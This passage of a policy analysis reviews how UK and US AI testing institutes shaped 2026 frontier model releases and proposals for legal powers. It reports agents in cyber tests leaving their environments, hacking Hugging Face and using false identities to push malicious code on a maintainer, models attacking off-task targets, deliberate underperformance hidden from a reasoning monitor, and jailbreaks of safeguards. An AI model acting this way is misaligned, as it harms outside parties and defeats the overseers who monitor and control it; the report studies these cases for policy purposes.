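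OpenAI's practice in September was mixed. Its card for GPT-6 Astra plotted success at building exploits against the number of tokens used, much as AISI recommends. OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a long time to attack a browser. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. That success was against a version that lacked some security protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release.

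OpenAI placed Astra below High for AI self-improvement. One of the five tests in this category was a shortened version that allowed five hours instead of ten. OpenAI had introduced this set of tests with GPT-5.6, so it may have chosen the five-hour limit before AISI published its July findings.

The card's assessment of dangerous abilities does not attribute any change in test budgets to AISI. OpenAI had also reported token use in June, and McFadyen and colleagues cite work by Meta and Anthropic that found similar gains from extra computing power. AISI may have encouraged larger budgets, but there is no public evidence that it caused a developer to adopt them.

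### Methods and tools that others can use

UK AISI has published its test software since April 2024, when it released Inspect. According to its list of its work, it has since added ControlArena, for experiments on controlling untrustworthy models, and Transect, which helps people follow what an agent did in a long test. Another tool, optstop, keeps running a test until the result is precise enough. That could narrow the wide margins of error on results such as one success in ten attempts.

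A developer can use these tools without giving AISI access to a model or accepting AISI's conclusions. The tools could therefore influence many developers, though their influence leaves little evidence. In the Astra card, OpenAI mentions that AISI used a version of Inspect for its own simulations. The card doesn't attribute any of the cyber benchmarks behind the Critical decision to either institute.

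There is better evidence that OpenAI uses some of AISI's measurements. When OpenAI discusses Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, it cites AISI's estimate that this ability had grown about tenfold. AISI also attacks the monitors that AI companies run internally and shares what it learns. Such work affects how a developer detects misbehaviour but does not determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

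### Agents that acted against outsiders

OpenAI disclosed that agents taking a cyber test had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and acted maliciously on the internet. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI and a second independent tester reported further cases on 4 August.

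AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident during the institute's own comparison of two cyber ranges. The comparison involved 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the activity and found no evidence of real-world harm.

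AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access so that it could measure their full ability. The agents had therefore not broken out of a closed environment. AISI had also not told them which online actions were forbidden, and errors in some instructions made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to complete the task legitimately.

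AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are weak evidence of how often either model would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI also could not tell to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

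AISI had no product to sell and had to admit serious mistakes, so its case is hard to explain as a publicity stunt. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected such a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new products. AISI had relied on general security monitoring instead of watching the test as it ran, and it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It also had some warning, because in April an agent in one of its test environments had worked out that it was at AISI and identified a member of staff.

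The incident made AISI's advice on budgets harder to follow. To measure a model's full capabilities, an evaluator should give it plenty of time and realistic tools, but both also give it more opportunity to do harm. AISI responded with tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also planned an independent review by METR.

### What the developers changed

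OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It isolated its training systems more strictly, expanded monitoring and, according to OpenAI, did not restart a large training run until 28 August. It also built a test in which a model could attack surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did.

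These changes followed OpenAI's own incident, and its announcements do not credit either institute. They came around the time of its first decision on Astra, announced on 7 August, three days after AISI's disclosure. But that decision was based on tests of Astra's abilities, and OpenAI said that Astra had not been involved at Hugging Face. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to outside testers. Because developers can refuse testers access, they can also make such controls a condition of access.

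In its card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic said it had judged Fable 5 to pose "very low" alignment risk (the risk that the model itself acts against people's intentions). AISI's incident began on 25 July. In its card for the next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk to "low", citing greater uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures".

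AISI's report probably contributed to the change, since an Anthropic model took most of the actions it describes. But Anthropic also had its own incidents to consider, and it does not single out the ones AISI reported in the passage. The change concerned the company's overall estimate of risk, and Anthropic does not say there that any model had crossed a capability threshold.

Neither AISI's report nor OpenAI's August and September announcements mention CAISI in connection with the incidents.

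### The first Critical model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and rated it Critical in cybersecurity. As a precaution, it also rated the model High in biology and chemistry, as it had with GPT-5.6.

In April, OpenAI included results from both institutes in its assessment of GPT-5.5's abilities. In the same part of Astra's card, it names only Irregular and SecureBio as outside testers. In August, OpenAI had promised government tests. These may have taken place in secret, but the card's assessment includes no results from them.

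Irregular's findings were less alarming than OpenAI's. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems" but had not successfully attacked fully hardened targets. OpenAI had based its decision partly on its own tests against a hardened browser and operating system. That decision was cautious and consistent with the wording of the threshold. An institute could have offered a useful second opinion on whether those targets were representative.

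AISI did test Astra before release, but for alignment and for how easily people can monitor it. It built a new simulation based on the recent incidents, in which Astra faced a difficult hacking task and appeared to have been given internet access by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it attacked such targets in 2 of 500.

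On 28 September UK AISI added that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model. Both claims could be true if Astra obeys explicit limits better than its predecessors but acts more freely when its instructions are vague. Astra also often suspected that AISI's environment was simulated, and it might behave differently if it thought the targets were real.

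AISI's second set of results concerned monitoring. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also followed instructions about what its written reasoning should contain 93% of the time, up from 48%. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is less useful if the model needs little written reasoning or can control what that reasoning reveals. AISI did not conclude that Astra evades monitors, because it did not have time to finish testing the model as an agent.

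These results fit more clearly into OpenAI's framework than similar findings on GPT-5.6 had. For a Critical model, OpenAI requires safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself as well as by its users, so AISI's findings were relevant to whether those safeguards were good enough. OpenAI agreed that Astra was harder to monitor, but released it because its own tests showed that the model was more likely to respect security limits. When presenting AISI's results, OpenAI does not describe any change it made because of them.

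OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. There is no sign that Astra deliberately lowered its scores in the tests for its threshold ratings. But a future model that did so could affect threshold decisions, because a larger test budget would not reveal its real ability.

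The card also contains no jailbreak tests by AISI, although AISI had broken GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round. Four private organisations tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. Without a result from AISI, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards had improved enough to stop the testers who had the most success against the previous model.

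### Mythos 5.1 and the autumn releases

Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The article cites the Financial Times, whose unnamed sources said the decision had caused concern within the British government and AISI. The news came five weeks after AISI's incident report, but the timing alone does not show that the incident was the reason for the decision.

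Anthropic had allowed such tests before. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that the card for Mythos 5 included AISI's results. Anthropic still accepted some outside testing this time, since the new card cites findings from METR.

The refusal affected a public product as well as a restricted one. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the card, explains that the two are the same model, with added classifiers on Fable. The review describes Fable 5.1 as the most capable model available to the public when it came out. AISI therefore had no chance to examine the underlying model before Fable's release, and had no power to make Anthropic provide it.

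The table compares the releases of August and September.

| Release | Institute test before release | Finding | Developer's decision | Connection between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic declined AISI's test of Mythos 5.1 | None | Alignment risk raised from very low to low | Anthropic cites incident disclosures, which included AISI's |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI, on alignment and monitoring | Unauthorised attacks in simulations; reasoning harder to monitor | Critical in cybersecurity; High in biology and chemistry; below High in AI self-improvement | None stated; OpenAI cites its own tests and private testers |
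| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | None reported | None | High in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry; below High in AI self-improvement | None |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September. It reported that Sol's cyber abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.6 Sol, so neither new model raised much doubt about the boundary between High and Critical.

UK AISI's list of its work has no post on Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 or Meta's Muse Wonder, though AISI may have tested them privately. CAISI had testing agreements with Anthropic and Google by then, but had announced none with Meta.

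The latest post on AISI's list is from 26 October, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. An outside test with a large budget might have reduced Anthropic's uncertainty about whether Mythos 5.2 had reached the threshold for automating AI research.

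## August to December 2026, company-hired auditors and proposals for legal powers

In July, a British minister told Parliament that Britain could see new models early without a law because the leading companies already let AISI test them. Anthropic weakened that argument when it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI until after the model's release. In the autumn, MPs asked for legal powers, six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors, and members of Congress proposed regulators that could block a dangerous model.

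### Early access without a law

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended voluntary testing before a Commons committee on 8 July. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported his remarks on 6 August, after the agent incidents made them topical.

In the Business and Trade Committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Narayan said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States got models before release because a law required it. He said Britain was the only country besides the United States that could test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI at that stage. He attributed this access to "state capacity", meaning that the companies cooperate because AISI has staff and methods worth cooperating with. He did not rule out legislation, but argued that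 ministers should judge any change by its effect on this access.

The repairs OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2025 support his explanation, since both companies benefited from AISI's attacks on their safeguards. But this kind of access lasts only as long as a company finds it useful. Narayan himself called it "very tenuous", and the news about Mythos 5.1 two months later proved him right.

Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, wrongly said that AISI was not testing any of these models. He then pointed out that AISI had been unable to confirm OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 and had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a shortened testing period. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. When Maynard asked whether Britain could stop a model's release, Narayan agreed that it could not and added that it could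 not stop capable Chinese models either.

He concluded that the country had to prepare for these risks because it could not contain them. He took the same position in September (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). On this view, AISI's tests serve mainly to warn the government and the people who defend British networks, and thresholds stay with the developers. In a written answer in April, he had said that the government wanted most AI systems "regulated at the point of use" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). That policy does not cover capability thresholds, which govern decisions that developers make before anyone uses the model.

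### Pressure for a British law

Some parliamentarians had been pressing the government on AI regulation since before the agent incidents. On 4 June a peer asked when the government would launch its consultation on AI regulation, and whether it would make testing before deployment compulsory for high-risk systems, according to the debates website Parallel Parliament (2026). On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face, and what reporting rules applied to such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for immediate action and described the existing law as patchy, with no single body coordinating it.

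On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of the committee that had questioned him in July, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call AISI "highly effective" and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But they worry that it depends on the companies' goodwill and that its early access to their models has come under threat.

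Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, opened a long-term inquiry in October. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a first session at which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded, and AISI appeared last.

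On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any legal power to obtain a model, to verify a company's safety claims independently or to halt a release. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ", as they do when an institute disputes a developer's decision about a capability threshold.

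The first gap on the list is that there are no official definitions of acceptable harm or of risk thresholds. The committee wants the government to decide what risk is acceptable and to answer to Parliament for those decisions. This would be a bigger change than compulsory testing, because developers would have to meet thresholds written by someone else.

On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passages that Burnham read to MPs the next day. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also told Burnham that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

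Burnham responded with four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. Under independent verification, independent experts would check whether developers manage their risks effectively, and might work inside the companies. He offered the principles to start a conversation about international rules. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also presents those rules as a task for many nations. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

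Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, went further on 5 December. She wanted it to be an established requirement that independent researchers get access to advanced models before release, like safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law requiring pre-release tests. He argued that companies in the United States and China build the leading models, and that Britain could lose access to them if it legislated alone.

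The risk is real, because British access already depends partly on Washington. Byrne said at the July hearing that the United States had recently delayed British access to some advanced models. But Reynolds objected mainly to laws that restrict the pace of development. A duty to give AISI a few weeks with a model is a much smaller demand, and a company that wanted British customers might well accept it.

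By early December the government had announced no bill to make testing compulsory, and there was no sign of the consultation that the peer had asked about in June. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers some related issues, and Byrne's committee planned to assess the bill's protections against the evidence on testing and incident reporting. Burnham has not ruled out British measures before international talks conclude.

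### The White House accord

The American government also chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments. Each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that prevent the model from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
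- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems it identifies
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that oversees this work, receives the auditors' reports and makes sure that staff fix the problems

The accord has no penalties. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) quotes Trump calling it "morally binding" and praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The two institutes and several private testers had been examining models for more than two years, but Trump argued that outsiders would find this very hard because models are so complex. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to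 regulating them.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start. Its text acknowledges that legislators may eventually turn the measures into law.

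None of the four commitments gives CAISI a role. The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, which is close to what CAISI was set up to do. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Meta and Nvidia signed, although CAISI has announced no agreement with either company.

The commitments also do not require a company to have capability thresholds. A signatory must monitor what its models can do, but it still decides which abilities call for stronger safeguards.

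Trump soon set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. It reports to him and his chief of staff, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Its four leaders come from the intelligence services, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and none from the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI.

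The accord came without dates. The force agreed some with the companies in early December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

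The auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company must also hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards, so the auditor may at first have little to audit against.

### Auditors and the institutes' findings

A developer could use its auditor in place of an institute. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites METR's findings, although the company had refused to let AISI run a test before release. From January, a company doing the same could also say it was meeting its commitments to the White House.

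But the accord gives auditors the job of assessing whether controls work, while the institutes also measure what models can do. A company could have excellent controls and still be wrong about whether a model has reached a threshold. An auditor who interpreted the job broadly might check whether the company followed its own framework in making that judgment, but no commitment requires this. Private auditors will also usually lack the classified information on weapons and cyberattacks that governments can use in tests.

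Some of the auditors' work will probably repeat what the institutes do, but the repetition can be worth paying for. AISI broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards even though four private organisations had already worked on them. If OpenAI had relied on those four alone, it would have released the model without knowing about AISI's jailbreaks.

Ideally, auditors would use the institutes' findings. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before AISI could confirm that the company had repaired the safeguards AISI had broken. An auditor with continuous access could have rerun AISI's attack on the final version and reported the result to the board committee, which the accord requires to make sure that staff fix the problems. Neither institute can report to a company's board in this way. But the developer would first have to show the auditor AISI's report, and the accord lets the developer decide whether to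 do so.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions. The four commitments don't require anyone to publish the results. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. If auditors' reports are published with similar redactions, outsiders will be no better able than they are now to assess a developer's decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

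### CAISI's staff and the White House

As the companies prepared to hire auditors, the White House was becoming more involved with CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises a 12 October report in The Information about a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI six months earlier.

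The Associated Press gave a slightly different account on 8 November, in a story ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts come from different sources and agree on the direction of the change, but not on how formal it is.

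Such a change could give CAISI's findings more political weight. Kratsios and Cairncross lead the two offices that reportedly asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June. A developer has little to fear from a worrying CAISI result that stays within a technical agency, but might hesitate to place the model below a threshold if the result went straight to people who could ask for a delay. Some people also told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring CAISI prominence and money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

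The same closeness could make CAISI's findings less believable. The president wants the technology industry to police itself, and critics fear that officials might alter or play down results to suit the industry. If CAISI reported a serious danger in a model from a company in dispute with the administration, as Anthropic was in June, the company could dismiss the finding as political pressure. Developers may also share less about weaknesses in their products if they think the information will reach the White House.

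Publication would let outsiders judge for themselves, but the public usually learns of CAISI's results on American models only when a developer puts them in a system card. The Associated Press reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, which is slightly too strong because CAISI published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in September. CAISI has also had no permanent director since the summer, and the head of NIST is acting as its director. The lack of a permanent director leaves CAISI in a weak position to resist pressure.

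The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. In a statement, it cited the Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers, and promised continued American leadership "for the benefit of the American people". It did not deny the reporting arrangement or explain how CAISI's findings would stay independent.

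### Legal powers in force and on offer

The European Union has the strongest powers already in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the agent incidents, possibly within the month. Some lawyers argue that the law does not cover tests inside a company because it exempts research.

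American states have passed narrower laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes legislation in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such laws can hold a company to what it publishes, but the company still writes its own thresholds.

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in other ways:

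- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

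Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His proposal includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic had refused AISI a test months earlier. The two positions are compatible, since a company may resist a burden unless its rivals share it.

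The table compares these measures with what AISI and CAISI cannot compel.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What government could compel | Could government overrule a threshold call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Evaluation; a halt to a dangerous model | In effect, by blocking the model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Evaluation; a delay until approval | In effect, by refusing approval |
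| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Evaluation from inside the company; a halt; slower growth in capabilities | In effect, by blocking the model or limiting its successors |
| Amodei's plan | Outline | Outside testing; evaluation from inside the company; a halt to training | In effect, by blocking training |
| EU AI Act | In force | Evaluation; restrictions on sale | In effect, within the EU |
| Commons committee's report | Recommendations | Access; verification; a halt to release | Yes, if government wrote the thresholds |

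The American and European measures would mostly let a government act on a model without changing the developer's classification of it. If OpenAI rated a model High and a regulator's tests suggested it was Critical, the regulator could refuse to approve the release under the MONITOR Act, but OpenAI could still describe the model as High in its system card.

Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model needs safeguards against theft and internal misuse while it is still in development. A regulator that could act only at release would be too late to address those dangers. Evaluators inside the company, or a regulator with legal power over training, could address them earlier.

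A general right to evaluate a model would also leave some problems unsolved. Early access to GPT-5.5 and o1 did not guarantee AISI a working version or enough time. A law, or the rules made under it, would have to specify how long testers get, which version they receive, whether it refuses fewer requests than the public one, and which internal results the developer must share. A right to publish would need its own clause, because a regulator that could block a model but not explain why would leave the public as poorly informed as the classified cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409 does.

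### The case against compulsion

Legislation moves slowly compared with model development. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, while GPT-6 Astra came only 13 months after GPT-5. Thresholds also need frequent correction. Anthropic published five versions of its policy in 2026, and OpenAI did not discover that its wording on misaligned models was ambiguous until it had to apply it. If a statute had fixed the thresholds of 2023, regulators would now be measuring some of the wrong things. Legislators could avoid this by putting the power to test and block in law and leaving the tests and thresholds to guidance, which a regulator can revise. However, that would give the regulator wide discretion, and developers could find it hard to know in advance what they had to do.

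Secrecy is harder to reconcile with legal powers than with voluntary testing, in which an institute and a developer can share secrets without having to prove anything to a judge. When a regulator blocks a product, the company can normally demand reasons and challenge them in court. Those reasons might reveal private test questions, a working jailbreak or details of how to build a weapon. The company would also have to trust the regulator with unreleased models and accounts of its own weaknesses. Courts can hear such evidence in private, but then the public cannot judge whether the regulator was right.

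Few people can do this work, and governments pay them less than the companies do. Metreweli compared AISI's annual funding of £80 million with more than £2 trillion of worldwide spending on AI. Although AISI could choose what to test, it did not have time to finish examining Astra as an agent. A regulator with a duty to examine every advanced model would have to spend less expert time on each one or make companies wait. CAISI, with an eighth of AISI's budget and no permanent head, could not take on such a duty without far more money and staff. This is a good argument against imposing the duty before funding it, but not against giving the institutes a right of access to the models they have time to test.

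People who have seen the voluntary system work worry that legal powers would make developers less candid. When OpenAI gave AISI access to its safeguards in 2025, the worst result it faced was a list of flaws to fix. If the same findings could keep a product off the market, the company's lawyers would probably want to review each document before sharing it, and engineers would volunteer less information. The institutes have had the most influence over such fixes, so compulsion could damage the part of the relationship that works best.

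In other industries, companies answer to a regulator on some matters and seek its advice on others. A law could set a minimum level of access while leaving closer cooperation voluntary. Candour also has limits under the present system, as AISI discovered with Mythos 5.1. One way to protect it would be for AISI to keep its confidential work on safeguards while another body decides whether to restrict a model.

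Large developers might also shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic or OpenAI can afford a permanent team of government evaluators on its premises, while a smaller rival might not survive a 90-day wait. The leading companies also employ many of the people who know enough to write the rules. Onwurah raised a related concern in her September letter about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. He had taken a senior role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it in AI.

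Legislators can reduce the burden on smaller companies by applying the rules only to the most capable models. They cannot easily remove the large developers' advantage in expertise, but that advantage also exists under voluntary testing. A legal right of access would at least give an institute less reason to avoid offending the companies it tests.
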